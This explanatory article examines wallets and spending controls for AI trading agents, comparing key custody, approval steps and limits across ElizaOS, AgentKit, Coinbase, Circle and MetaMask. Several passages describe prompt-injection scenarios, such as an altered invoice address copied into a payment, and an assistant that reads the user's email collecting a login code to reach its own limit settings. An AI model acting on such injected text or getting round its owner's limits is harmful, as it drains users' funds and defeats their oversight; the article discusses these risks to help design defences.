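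Coinbase's architecture page doesn't include an approval step between the model's choice of a tool and the method that carries it out. Any approval has to come from the wallet, the framework running the model, or the developer's own code. In Virtuals' instructions for GAME, functions also run as soon as a worker calls them. Both sources describe defaults, but released code can differ from its documentation, and neither source shows how many developers add an approval step.

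All three allow for human involvement. Gao and colleagues list "human-in-the-loop" as a feature of both Eliza and LangGraph. The label means only that a developer can involve a person, but readers can easily mistake it for a safeguard that is already on.

It also matters which part of the system asks for the user's approval. General assistants such as OpenClaw can learn new tasks from "skills", which are files of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish, and two skills for swapping tokens on Solana handle approval differently. ClawHub's *Solana Easy Swap* is meant to quote, sign, send and confirm a swap after a single chat message. Under the instructions in Implexa's *Solana Swaps*, the assistant should show the expected proceeds, the effect on the price and the minimum the user will receive, then wait for a "yes". For a retry, it should get a new quote and ask again, because prices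 can move while the user is deciding.

Implexa's skill instructs the model to ask for approval before a swap, but the assistant can already run the command that performs it. If the model overlooks the instruction, or a malicious message persuades the model to ignore it, nothing else in the skill's instructions prevents the trade. A wallet that won't sign until its owner presses a button offers stronger protection, because the model can't press the button.

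ElizaOS may offer another place for a check. Documentation hosted by Mintlify describes Evaluators that can block or rewrite a message before the program stores it. They could catch a suspicious request, such as one to empty the wallet, but they can't replace an approval because they run before there is a quote or transaction to examine.

The sample code for transfers also doesn't restrict who can request one, because the function that checks whether the transfer Action is available looks only for a private key. If a developer connected an agent using this code to a public Discord channel without any other restriction, a stranger could ask it to send SOL. The developer would have to limit who can give the agent orders. Asking for approval in the same channel wouldn't help if the stranger could also answer "yes".

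### Requested and scheduled actions

A language model runs only when something calls it. If a user's message triggers the call, the agent is acting on request. A timer lets the agent act while its user is asleep, which is what people usually imagine an autonomous trader doing. An event such as a sudden price change can also start the agent if the developer has written code to watch for it.

GAME supports both kinds of trigger. A developer can give a worker a single task, such as answering a user's message on Telegram, and the worker stops when it finishes. Or the developer can start the whole agent with an interval of 60 seconds. The planner then returns to its goal up to once a minute and creates its own tasks without further messages. Virtuals also provides a command that runs the agent for one step, so the developer's own program can control when each step runs.

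Suppose the goal is to keep half of a portfolio in USDC. The wallet has 3 SOL and 150 USDC, and one SOL costs 150 dollars. SOL makes up three quarters of the value, so the planner decides to sell 1 SOL, which leaves 300 dollars in each. This is the same swap as in the ElizaOS example, but nobody asked for it. A person set the goal and started the timer, perhaps weeks earlier, and the model worked out the trade.

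ElizaOS's standard sequence begins with an incoming message. Its Solana plug-in has a timer, but the timer only refreshes the balances every two minutes and doesn't call the model. Installing the plug-in makes trading possible, but the agent won't start trading on its own unless some code prompts it. Developers can write a timer to do this, and elizaOS describes the plug-in as suitable for both automated and user-directed use. In January 2025, Gao and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit system for routine processes among the framework's limitations, and suggested that developers who need one might prefer other tools, such as Dify or Coze. AgentKit leaves the trigger to whatever program is running the model.

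Scheduling and approval are separate choices. An agent that checks the market every minute and sends trade proposals to its user's phone acts unprompted but can't trade without the user's approval, so Mao and colleagues would class it as a co-pilot. An agent that immediately carries out a user's request to "swap 1 SOL for USDC" has execution autonomy, though the user made the decision. A requested swap, a scheduled swap and a swap that the operator signed by hand can all look the same on the ledger.

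## Who holds the keys?

In the swap example, ElizaOS's Solana plug-in signed with a private key that it had loaded when the agent started. The plug-in could use the key without anyone's permission, and so could anyone who copied it. Most wallet products for agents instead give the agent a credential, such as a login session or an access key, that lets it request signatures from a separate system. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* describes this separation, in which the agent's own key proves who is making the request and a different key controls the funds.

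The difference between a private key and a credential matters most after a theft. The owner can cancel a stolen credential but cannot replace a stolen private key, because the key determines its account's address. The key's owner can only try to move the money to a new account before the thief does.

### A private key in the agent's settings

ElizaOS's plug-in for Ethereum and similar networks requires a private key in its settings, according to elizaOS's *Overview*. The framework also has a built-in wallet that can generate keys. According to elizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto*, the program keeps these keys in memory while it runs and saves them as plain text in a configuration file that only the file's owner can open. The developers plan to offer the operating system's password store as an alternative.

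These file permissions protect the key from other users of the computer but not from the agent, which runs under the owner's account. The model doesn't need the key in its prompt, but any plug-in running in the same process could read the key, and so could a model with a tool for opening files or running commands. The built-in wallet also has an export function that returns the raw keys to a caller who supplies a valid token and an explicit confirmation. Generating a new wallet overwrites the old key without a backup, so any money at the old address can't be moved unless someone saved a copy of that key.

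Signing happens entirely on the operator's machine, so no company can refuse a payment. An operator who is also the user can load the key into an ordinary wallet and withdraw at any time, but other users cannot because the operator has the key.

elizaOS offers two stronger arrangements. In the first, the agent runs in a sandbox and sends unsigned transactions to a separate signing service, which checks them against a policy, signs the acceptable ones and returns only the result. The service can also hold a payment until a person approves it, for five minutes by default. A plug-in that signs with its own copy of the key, like the one in the swap example, does not go through this check.

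The second arrangement uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The agent's code runs inside the TEE and derives the key there, and elizaOS claims that nobody can extract the key. The TEE can also give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code is running. elizaOS's *TEE integration* calls the feature optional and adds, "Most agents don't need it." That may be right for chatbots, but an agent that handles other people's money is a good candidate for a TEE.

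### Keys in a provider's enclave

Coinbase's *Wallet Management* lists two alternatives to Coinbase's default wallet for AgentKit developers: a wallet from Privy, which Stripe owns, and a Solana key that the program reads from its settings. The Solana option has the same weaknesses as a key in ElizaOS's settings. In May 2026, Coinbase also listed an option based on Viem and EthAccount, two code libraries for signing on Ethereum.

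Coinbase keeps the keys for its default wallet in TEEs that it rents from Amazon, called Nitro Enclaves. Coinbase's *Security* and a post by AWS describe how a payment gets its signature:

1. The developer's program signs the request with a Wallet Secret, a key that identifies the developer but doesn't control any coins.
2. Coinbase's ordinary servers check a second credential and pass the request to the enclave through its local data channel.
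3. Software in the enclave verifies the developer's signature, confirms that the request satisfies the developer's rules, decrypts the account's private key and signs the transaction.
4. The enclave returns the result through the same channel.

The enclave has no permanent storage, and even an administrator cannot log in to it. Amazon's key-management service helps decrypt the private keys only for a program whose code matches an approved fingerprint. In *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, Coinbase claims that the unencrypted key is never exposed, even to Coinbase. These are vendors' claims, and a Coinbase engineer co-wrote the AWS post. Even if they are accurate, developers must still trust Coinbase to write the enclave's software correctly and not to approve a different program later.

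An AgentKit agent with this wallet therefore needs the Wallet Secret but never sees the private key. Coinbase's *Update Wallet Secret* tells developers to replace a compromised secret promptly, and the old one stops working as soon as it is replaced. However, Coinbase uses a single secret for all of a developer's accounts. A developer with ten agents could lose money from all ten wallets through one leak, and replacing the secret would interrupt all ten agents. Developers can also export their private keys, which gives them a way to leave Coinbase.

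According to Privy's *Secure enclaves*, the company splits each private key into two encrypted shares, and the full key exists only inside an enclave.

Developers can also build services in which end users own the wallets and let an agent sign transactions. AWS's payment service works this way with Coinbase and Privy wallets. According to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*, a user with a Coinbase wallet authorises the agent for 7 to 90 days, 30 by default. A user with a Privy wallet adds the agent's key as an extra signer, and the permission lasts until the user revokes it. Either way, the agent can then sign payments without asking the user to approve each one. AWS disclaims custody of the wallets and responsibility for the transactions, and leaves it to developers to add safeguards such as human oversight.

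### Wallets with an email login

Coinbase's Agentic Wallet removes most of this setup. The user gets a wallet by entering an email address and the code sent to it. The agent can then send, trade or pay through a command-line program. Coinbase says the private keys stay in its own infrastructure. There is also a version for assistants that support MCP. According to Coinbase's *Quickstart*, users of this version add money and set spending limits in a separate wallet window, and the agent cannot change the limits.

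That separation depends on the user's mailbox. Coinbase's *FAQ* says the wallet is tied to the user's email and tells anyone who loses access to contact their email provider. An assistant that can read the user's email and operate a browser could, in principle, collect a login code and open the same window. Coinbase's promise that the agent cannot change its limits is therefore more reliable when the agent has no access to the user's email.

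Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, also uses an email login for its Agent Wallets but protects the key with multi-party computation (MPC). Two parties each hold a share of the private key and compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the whole key. Circle's scheme is "2-of-2", so signing requires both shares. Circle says that the agent never sees either share and that Circle cannot move funds on its own. The user also cannot sign without Circle.

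According to Circle, an email login to its wallet opens a 28-day session in which the agent can transfer, swap and bridge tokens, call smart contracts and sign messages. In June 2026, Circle promised users that it "cannot move funds without your authorization". The wording in the other version, that Circle cannot do so without the user's "involvement", is more accurate. A user who logged in three weeks ago has authorised the session but may not know about the payment the agent is making now.

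MetaMask's *Architecture* describes two custody modes for the company's Agent Wallet. In "server-wallet" mode, the key is held in a TEE. In the other mode, the user supplies a seed phrase, a list of words from which software calculates a wallet's private keys. The phrase can be stored in an environment variable on the agent's machine, which carries much of the risk of a raw key. In server-wallet mode, MetaMask sends approval requests to the user's phone or email, depending on how the user signed in. The phone is the better choice if the agent can read the user's email.

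### Local vaults and NFT wallets

MoonPay's open wallet standard keeps keys in an encrypted vault on the user's own computer, not in the agent's settings. A separate process does the signing, so the agent's software should receive signatures but never a key. No outside company has to approve a payment, and the user can withdraw with the vault's key. The weak point is the computer, because an agent that can control the user's whole account on it may be able to find the credentials that open the vault or interfere with the signing process.

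Virtuals Protocol identifies each agent with its own non-fungible token (NFT) and attaches the agent's wallet to that token. It used ERC-6551, an Ethereum standard that gives an NFT its own account. The account is a smart contract, so it has no private key. By default, whoever holds the NFT controls the account, so selling the NFT passes control to the buyer. The contract can also accept other signers or restrict what the holder can do.

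Control of the agent's money therefore depends on who or what holds the NFT. If an operator holds it in an ordinary wallet, the operator's private key controls the money, but if another smart contract holds it, that contract's rules do.

TON, the blockchain associated with the messaging app Telegram, has a similar design that separates the owner from the agent. Each wallet in TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* is a smart contract, issued as a non-transferable NFT, that stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. The agent creates its own key pair and keeps the private key. TON warns that nobody has audited the contracts and recommends using them only on a test network.

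### Access to an exchange account

Coinbase for Agents connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to the user's existing Coinbase account instead of giving the agent its own wallet. Coinbase holds the coins in that account. Most trades are orders within Coinbase, so the agent doesn't need a blockchain signature for each one. The user signs in and chooses what the agent may do and which portfolios it may use, and Coinbase's servers check those permissions on every call.

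The agent can move funds between the user's own portfolios and make small x402 payments to a fixed list of data providers. It has no tool for withdrawing money, so it cannot send the balance to a stranger's address. Coinbase recommends confining the agent to a separate portfolio that holds only money the user is willing to risk. To disconnect the agent, the user revokes the connection in the account's security settings. Deleting the agent's instructions or clearing the chat does not revoke its access.

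A second version runs from the command line with an API key, which Coinbase tells users to create with permission to trade and transfer. On Linux, users also have to install a password store to avoid keeping the secret in plain text. A thief with that key could do anything the agent can, but the lack of a withdrawal tool should limit what they could take.

### Which of these is self-custody?

The table compares the designs as their documentation describes them. "Provider" means the company that runs the wallet service.

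| Design | Does the agent's software ever see the key? | Can the provider block or freeze a transfer? | Can the user withdraw without the agent? | Can the user cut the agent off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS with a key in its settings | Yes | No provider is involved | Yes, with a copy of the key | Only by stopping the program or moving the money |
| AgentKit with Coinbase's default wallet | No, according to Coinbase | Yes | The developer can, through Coinbase or with an exported key | The developer can, by replacing the Wallet Secret |
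| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | No, according to Coinbase | Yes | Yes, by signing in through Coinbase | Yes, by removing the tool or moving the money |
| Circle Agent Wallets | No, according to Circle | Yes | Yes, if Circle co-signs | By moving the money; the session also expires |
| MetaMask's server-wallet mode | No, according to MetaMask | Yes | Yes, by signing in through MetaMask | Yes, by clearing the agent's session |
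| MoonPay's local vault | It should not | No provider has to co-sign | Yes, with the vault's key | Yes, by removing its access to the signing process |
| Virtuals' NFT wallet | The account has no key; the NFT holder's key matters | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the user controls the NFT | Depends on who controls the NFT and the contract's rules |
| Coinbase for Agents | No, Coinbase has the keys | Yes | Yes, through the ordinary account | Yes, by revoking the connection |

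With stablecoins, the issuer also has some control in every row. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, so even a user who alone holds the private key can lose the use of those coins.

Self-custody ordinarily means that the user alone controls the key. The ElizaOS design meets that standard if the user is also the operator, as does a local vault. An NFT wallet can meet it if the user holds the NFT directly. The other designs need a company's cooperation to produce a signature or release the money.

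Vendors use the term "self-custody" more loosely. MetaMask describes its Agent Wallet as "fully self-custodial", although one of its two modes keeps the key on a server. Coinbase recommends Agentic Wallet to people who want a self-custody wallet for an agent, and states in its FAQ that the wallet is not custodial. Yet Coinbase's document *Agentic Wallet* calls the product "Coinbase-managed", and the developer documentation for Base calls it a "managed wallet". Coinbase also describes what appears to be AgentKit's default wallet as "non-custodial" in one place and "backend-controlled or custodial" in another.

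These companies seem to use "self-custodial" to mean that they cannot spend the user's money on their own. If true, that is an advantage over an ordinary exchange account, where the company holds the coins and customers depend on its solvency. But users may not be able to spend the money without the company. If the provider closed or refused to sign, they would need an exported key or some other means of recovery. Coinbase lets developers export keys from its enclave and advertises exportable keys for the wallets that developers embed in apps, but it is less clear whether Agentic Wallet users can export theirs. Circle uses the term more narrowly, only for local wallets that users import from their own key or seed phrase and store under the open wallet standard.

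The term also gives little information about the agent. The ElizaOS design has the strictest self-custody in the table and is the only one that routinely gives the agent's code access to the key.

### Screening and permitted mistakes

A provider that takes part in signing can check a transaction before it becomes irreversible. Coinbase checks every transfer from its developer wallets against the sanctions list of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and blocks payments to listed addresses. Agentic Wallet adds "know your transaction" (KYT) checks, which look for signs that a payment or address is high-risk. Coinbase also applies its usual monitoring to payments through Coinbase for Agents. Circle screens transfers against sanctions lists as well.

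MetaMask checks for more kinds of harm. It simulates supported transactions on Ethereum-type networks to see how they would change the user's balances, then has the security company Blockaid scan them for threats. MetaMask says that it automatically rejects malicious transactions, but it also lists them among those the user can be asked to approve. It evidently does not expect the checks to catch everything, since it offers subscribers up to $10,000 a month in coverage for eligible transactions that pass them.

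None of these checks can establish what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a 120 USDC invoice from its wallet. An attacker has put their own address on the invoice, and the model copies that address into the payment request. The request comes from a valid session, the amount is within the limit, and the address is new, so it isn't on any sanctions list. The enclave signs the request and the user loses the 120 USDC, although the private key never left the enclave.

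Keeping the key away from the agent still limited the loss. An attacker with the key could have taken all 400 USDC and anything the user deposited later, but the altered invoice got them only one payment, and the user can stop the agent before it makes another. The loss could be larger if the agent can also sign messages, since a signed message can give someone else permission to withdraw tokens later.

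Blocking withdrawals prevents this theft but not bad trades. In Coinbase's tests of Coinbase for Agents, less capable models could order the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars when the user meant ether priced in USDC. That error costs little, but the same agents can trade futures, where misreading an instruction could cost far more. Coinbase tells users that they alone are responsible for reviewing and authorising what the agent does.

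AWS also says the enclave behind Coinbase's wallets must not "blindly sign every authenticated request" because someone else may get hold of a developer's credentials. Coinbase therefore lets developers set rules on destinations and amounts, which the enclave checks before signing. Such a rule would have stopped payment of the altered invoice only if somebody had listed the permitted recipients beforehand.

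## What spending limits apply?

Wallet companies differ in the spending limits they apply by default. Circle caps an agent wallet at 100 USDC a month if nobody sets a limit. Coinbase and MetaMask publish no default spending cap, and developers who use ElizaOS or AgentKit have to add any limits on amounts or recipients themselves.

### Coinbase, Circle and MetaMask

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* lists adjustable caps per transaction and per session for the command-line version of the wallet. In the version for assistants that support MCP, the user sets the same two caps by hand in the wallet window. Coinbase gives the example of 5 cents per payment and 5 dollars per session, which allows 100 payments of the maximum size. A user who doesn't set caps may have none. Coinbase also doesn't specify when one session ends and the next begins.

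An agent without caps could do more damage through the command line, where it can send USDC to any address and trade tokens, than through MCP. Coinbase lets the MCP agent pay only for x402 services and reserves other transfers for the user. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes an assistant that moves savings at night under settings the user chose earlier, so its safety depends on those settings.

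Circle offers finer control. A user who sets a custom limit must choose caps per transaction, day, week and month, and no cap may exceed the next. The caps cover USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, so a wallet that holds mostly ether needs other rules too. Users can also restrict which recipients or smart contracts the agent may deal with, using allowlists of permitted addresses or blocklists of forbidden ones. Circle recommends one transfer limit for all Ethereum-type networks plus a contract allowlist on each network the agent uses. It rejects any request that breaks a rule and emails the user a code to confirm each rule change. The limits don't work on test networks, so developers can't try them with test tokens.

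MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two settings for wallets whose keys are on the company's servers. In Guard Mode, the agent can transact without approval only with networks, contracts and recipients on the user's allowlists, and only up to a dollar limit over any 24 hours. Anything else, including transactions over the limit, pauses until the user approves or rejects it. Beast Mode, meant for "power users", drops the allowlists and the daily limit, and only transactions that MetaMask flags as malicious or risky wait for approval. The user must approve a switch to Beast Mode, but a switch back takes effect at once.

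MetaMask asks the user to choose the daily limit at the first transaction. According to its *Outflow policy*, MetaMask simulates each transaction to estimate its value in dollars, and it counts transfers, swaps and deposits toward the limit. An agent that swaps 10 USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for DAI, another stablecoin, uses up 20 dollars of the limit, although the wallet still holds about 10 dollars. With a 100-dollar limit, the eleventh swap of the same 10 dollars would need approval. MetaMask says that its totals can be imprecise and tells users to fall back on allowlists when it can't simulate a transaction.

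Users who keep their own keys get less protection from Circle and MetaMask, and the strictest forms of self-custody have no company-enforced limit. Circle's limits and sanctions screening don't apply to local wallets that users import with their own key. MetaMask applies its trading modes only to wallets on its servers.

### What happens in ElizaOS and AgentKit if the developer sets nothing?

Neither framework appears to impose a spending limit of its own. ElizaOS's published swap function signs without checking the amount against a cap. The framework's separate signing service checks a policy, but the developer has to set the agent up to use it.

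AgentKit's default wallet can apply limits that the developer writes, such as "never exceed 1 ETH", an example from Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies*. Without any rules, Coinbase still screens recipients against the sanctions list but doesn't limit amounts. In the week Agentic Wallets launched, PolicyLayer, which sells spending controls, claimed that an agent connected to Coinbase's MCP server could drain the whole wallet. It made the same complaint about other firms' servers. PolicyLayer's own product also allows everything until the customer adds rules.

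Coinbase recommends AgentKit for agents that need to call arbitrary smart contracts. Spending limits are harder to write for these agents because the cost of a contract call may not be clear until someone simulates it, whereas a cap on a USDC payment needs only one number.

| Product | Limits the user or developer can set | Amount if nobody sets one | Payment over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Per transaction and per session | None published | Coinbase checks the cap before sending |
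| Circle Agent Wallets | Per transaction, day, week and month; address rules | 100 USDC a month | Circle rejects it |
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Rolling 24-hour limit; allowlists | None; MetaMask asks the user to choose | Waits for approval |
| MetaMask, Beast Mode | No spending limit | None | No limit to exceed; flagged transactions wait for approval |
| AgentKit with Coinbase's default wallet | Rules the developer writes | None published | The enclave refuses to sign |
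| ElizaOS with a trading plug-in | Whatever the developer adds | None in the published swap code | Depends on the developer's code |

Defaults vary between two other products. WaaP, the two-party wallet for AgentKit agents, sets no daily limit on new accounts, according to human.tech's *Policy Controls*. But if the user has turned on two-factor authentication, every transaction needs approval until they set a limit. The suggested starting limit for real money is 50 dollars a day. In AWS's payment service, a developer who sets a spending limit for a session must state a maximum amount, according to AWS's *SessionLimits*.

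An agent with no cap can spend its entire balance. Circle advises people who run trading strategies to start with small amounts and commit only money they are comfortable spending, which is sensible advice for any framework.

### Where the limit is enforced

A developer can put a spending limit, such as $25, in the model's prompt, the agent's code, a provider's service or a smart contract. The location determines which failures can disable the limit.

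A spending cap written in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The model usually will, but it can misread an amount, lose track of what it has spent or follow a malicious message. Circle's instructions tell AI assistants to confirm limit values with the user before setting them, which also depends on the model obeying. Circle's service adds a stronger check by emailing the user a code before it accepts the change, whatever the model does. The user still has reason to check the numbers, because the sample command in the instructions allows 50,000 USDC a month, 500 times the default.

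Limits enforced by ordinary code in the agent's software are more dependable, because no message can change the result of comparing two numbers. With kova, a code library for agent wallets, developers write the limits in TypeScript. According to its documentation, the agent "can never bypass these rules, no matter what". That claim is reasonable if "the agent" means the model and every payment goes through the library. It is too strong for the program as a whole, because the operator or an intruder who controls the computer can edit the rules.

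Fireblocks, which supplies wallets to businesses, has a payment tool that checks whether a wallet holds enough money before the agent pays. Fireblocks warns developers that this check is not a spending limit. For example, a $400 payment from a wallet holding $500 would pass. Developers are meant to set actual limits in Fireblocks' policy rules, which are separate from the agent's tool.

Coinbase, Circle and MetaMask enforce spending limits in their own services, after the agent makes a request and before the transaction is signed. A confused model or a faulty plug-in can't spend past the cap, because the agent's software can't produce the signature alone. The user has to trust the company to apply the limits correctly, and access to the settings needs protecting. Cobo, which sells a similar wallet, also prevents changes to the limits once the agent's working agreement, which it calls a pact,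 takes effect.

A smart contract can also hold the money and apply the cap itself. Implexa's *Agent Wallet SDK Skill* advertises a toolkit for such wallets on Base, with per-transaction and daily budgets and a queue for payments that need approval. The network's computers enforce the contract's code, so the cap doesn't depend on a wallet company being online or honest. But a mistake in the code can be hard to correct, and the user depends on whoever wrote or audited it.

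| Where the 25-dollar cap is | Does it hold if someone deceives the model? | Does it hold if an intruder controls the agent's computer? |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Not reliably | No |
| In the agent's code | Yes, if every payment goes through that code | No |
| In the provider's service | Yes | Yes, if the intruder can't change the settings |
| In a smart contract | Yes | Yes, if the owner's key is elsewhere |

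### How much can a capped agent lose?

Suppose a wallet holds $500, and the provider caps each transaction at $25 but doesn't limit the number of transactions. An agent that malfunctions and keeps paying the wrong party can empty the wallet in 20 payments. At one payment a minute, the user has about 20 minutes to notice.

Now add a cap of 100 dollars per session. Four payments use up the allowance, and the service refuses the fifth. After n sessions, the loss is at most

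L(n) = min(B, S × n),

where B is the balance, including any money the user adds in the meantime, and S is the session cap. With a balance of 500 dollars and a session cap of 100, the user can lose 100 dollars in one session, 300 in three and the full 500 in five or more. The transaction cap doesn't appear in the formula. It limits the cost of a single mistake and gives the user more time, because the same loss takes more payments.

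The amount a user can lose under the session cap therefore depends on how many sessions pass before somebody checks the account. A user who checks after each session can lose 100 dollars. If an unattended program opens a session every hour, the fifth session starts four hours after the first and could take the last of the money. So it matters that Coinbase doesn't define a session. A cap tied to the calendar avoids the problem. Under Circle's default of 100 USDC a month, emptying the same wallet would take at least four months, however often the agent logged in.

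Solana's *Wallet policies* recommends that developers set both a transaction cap, to catch obvious mistakes, and a daily cap, to contain an attack made up of many small transfers. The 25-dollar cap would have blocked the altered 120 USDC invoice, but it would also block every genuine invoice of that size. If a user raises the cap to 120 dollars so that the agent can pay its bills, five payments could again empty the wallet unless a session or daily cap also applies.

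### What a cap misses

A cap limits how much leaves the wallet, regardless of the value the agent receives in return. Suppose the agent swaps 25 USDC for a thinly traded token and receives tokens worth 15 dollars. After four such swaps, it has spent its 100 dollars for the session and holds tokens worth 60, so the user has lost 40 dollars even though every swap was within both caps.

A slippage limit catches only some of these losses, because it compares the result with the quote. If the quote was already poor, offering just 15 dollars' worth of tokens, the trade goes through. Catching a poor quote requires a second source of prices or a person who knows what the token should cost.

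Leverage further weakens the link between a spending cap and the user's possible loss. One of the requests MetaMask suggests for its Agent Wallet is a "5x long" on bitcoin with 100 dollars, which gains or loses as much as 500 dollars' worth of bitcoin would. The deposit adds 100 dollars to the daily total, but a 10% fall in bitcoin's price would cost the user 50 dollars, compared with 10 dollars without leverage.

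MetaMask's Transaction Shield covers up to $10,000 of losses a month, but only some kinds of loss. According to MetaMask's *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield*, it costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year and covers up to 100 transactions a month. Subscribers must claim within 21 days, and MetaMask pays in mUSD, a dollar stablecoin. The cover applies when MetaMask's checks pass a transaction that turns out to be malicious. *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (2025), from MetaMask's developer Consensys, excludes "purely economic loss", hacked protocols and stolen keys, and states that the product is not insurance. MetaMask would not refund a swap at a bad price. It also excludes payments from one person to another, so it would not refund the altered invoice if the agent paid it by direct transfer.

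It isn't clear how this cover works for an agent. MetaMask promises it for eligible transactions in its Agent Wallet documentation, but the 2025 terms require that the user "was shown" that the transaction was covered. That condition suits a user who reads a confirmation screen better than one whose agent trades unattended. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, reads MetaMask's general terms as making the user responsible for what an authorised agent does, even in unauthorised transactions. An update in July 2026 clarified that consumers in the UK, the EU and the wider European Economic Area keep their statutory rights.

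### Missing controls in agent projects

Nobody has counted how many deployed agents run without a spending limit. The nearest evidence comes from problem reports on GitHub. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 117 repositories with at least 50 stars that combine AI agents with blockchains or payments, and collected 2,275 issues (reports filed by users and developers). After they removed duplicates and irrelevant material, 882 remained, of which 377 described a problem in at least one of seven categories.

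| Problem | Issues | Share of the 377 | Issues with a substantive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing security controls | 118 | 31.3% | 55 of 117 |
| Documentation gaps | 72 | 19.1% | 39 of 72 |
| Dependency and build failures | 72 | 19.1% | 52 of 72 |
| Monitoring and diagnosis gaps | 68 | 18.0% | 42 of 68 |
| Credential and signing failures | 33 | 8.8% | 19 of 33 |
| Failures in running transactions on a blockchain | 22 | 5.8% | 7 of 22 |
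| Payment settlement failures | 9 | 2.4% | 1 of 9 |

Some issues belong to two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Missing security controls were the most common complaint, but that category covers much more than spending limits, including poor input checks, weak access control and badly protected secrets. One project wrote its access credentials into its logs. The 31.3% figure is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure what share of agents are unsafe.

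Jin and colleagues could still open 376 of the issues when they looked for responses. Of these, 205 (54.5%) got a substantive response, meaning the project changed its code or documentation, added a test, diagnosed the problem or gave usable advice. Another 82 received only administrative handling, such as a label or closure, 78 had no visible response, and 11 were uncertain. Projects responded substantively to 47% of security reports, compared with 72% of reports about dependency and build failures.

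The issue labels call for some caution because language models assigned them. Two models classified each issue separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on missing security controls, with a kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). On blockchain failures the kappa was only 0.23, with one model finding 19 issues and the other 113, and the total after the third model's decisions was 22. For whether a project had responded, the kappa was 0.58. The ranking of security first is fairly reliable, because the first two models each put it at or near the top, but the exact response rates are less certain.

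Some of the repairs moved enforcement out of the agent's own software. In starknet-agentic, for example, an attack on the application could also have exposed its ability to sign, so the developers moved signing to a separate service that authenticates each request and checks it against a policy. Jin and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks, by default, verify the network, address, amount and user's intent before a sensitive action, and stop if any check fails.

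## How many deployed agents act without human approval?

Spending limits matter most when an agent pays without human approval, but no study reliably measures how many deployed agents do that. The best attempt so far is a May 2026 survey of DeFi investment agents by Yu and colleagues. They concluded that most of the ten projects they examined did not trade autonomously, and they could not confirm that the rest did.

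### Ten projects out of 1,900

Yu and colleagues started with two databases. CoinGecko, which tracks token markets, listed about 1,900 AI-tagged projects with a recorded market value. Messari, which tracks venture funding, listed 182 AI companies and projects that had raised a total of $1.87 billion. Fifty-two of these were also on CoinGecko.

The researchers counted 1,035 DeFi investment agents, which they defined as projects that worked with DeFi services, existed mainly to invest or give investment advice, and presented themselves as using AI. For the AI criterion, they deliberately accepted each project's own description. None of the criteria required a project to send transactions, let alone to do so without human approval, so the 1,035 are AI-branded investment products, some of which only give advice. The count is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that most of the listed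 projects were infrastructure, such as computing networks, because 1,035 is slightly more than half of the roughly 2,030 different projects in the two databases.

The researchers then left out bots that people run themselves, such as Hummingbot and Freqtrade, and chose ten publicly accessible services by judgement (purposive sampling). Within each type of strategy, they favoured projects with the most users or the most valuable tokens, but also sought variety in funding and in how much of the trading outsiders could see.

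| What the agent did | Projects | Did a person approve each transaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Traded pooled funds | Axelrod, ai16z's Eliza agent, Alpha Arena | The researchers could not verify this |
| Ran passive strategies, such as moving deposits between yield services | Axal, Giza | Not established; the researchers describe the strategies as automated |
| Gave advice or simulated trades | TrueNorth, Surf, AIXBT, Truth Terminal, Numerai Crypto | TrueNorth's users must approve its trades; the group as a whole did not execute trades autonomously |

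Yu and colleagues count the three projects in the first row as the ones that actively traded, and conclude that the vast majority of "agents" do not trade autonomously. But their categories describe investment strategy, not whether a human approves each action. A program that moves savings to a better rate without approval has execution autonomy even though its strategy is passive. Five of the ten projects act on their own if Axal, Giza and the three traders all work without approvals, but none of the ten is confirmed to do so.

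The sample can't give a percentage for the whole market either, because the researchers chose how many of the ten projects came from each type of strategy. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The data on the ten projects are also getting old, since they date from 30 November 2025, before Coinbase, MetaMask and others began selling wallets for existing agents.

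All three authors have ties to the crypto industry, two through Pantera Capital and the third through Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. The paper interprets weak results as signs of a young market, and those ties may have encouraged that interpretation.

### What the developers said

Yu and colleagues also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol about what they had meant to build and how closely agents' behavior in use matched it. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. The Virtuals team gave the more direct evidence, describing most of these agents as basic API integrations, meaning programs that call another company's service, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level".

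The ElizaOS team's remark that language models cannot trade well without human insight is about skill, and an agent that trades badly can still do so without human approval. The researchers nonetheless report that both interviews pointed to genuine autonomous execution being rare. They describe "a substantial share" of visible deployments as basic integrations in the abstract, but "the vast majority" in the conclusion.

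Virtuals makes money from agents, so its team had little reason to play down what they could do, which makes the admission more credible. The ElizaOS team, however, was already planning a marketplace in which people supply the insight, so it had a reason to be modest about the models. Neither team could have inspected every agent, especially since ElizaOS is free code that anyone can run privately. The researchers limit their finding to the deployments their interviewees knew best.

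A basic agent can still trade without supervision. For example, a simple program can ask a model once an hour whether to buy ether, then place the order through an exchange's API without anyone's approval. The interviews suggest that few agents were sophisticated, but they are only indirect evidence of how many had a person confirming each trade.

### Why a public wallet doesn't settle the question

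Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses: AIXBT, Axelrod, ai16z's Eliza agent and Alpha Arena. Anyone could look up those wallets' transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not determine whether software had carried them out or a person had signed them. This is the paper's most important result, because the same limitation applies to any study that relies on blockchain data, however large the sample.

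The ledger shows that the right key signed but not who or what used the key, so a trade an employee picked by hand can look identical to one the agent made unprompted.

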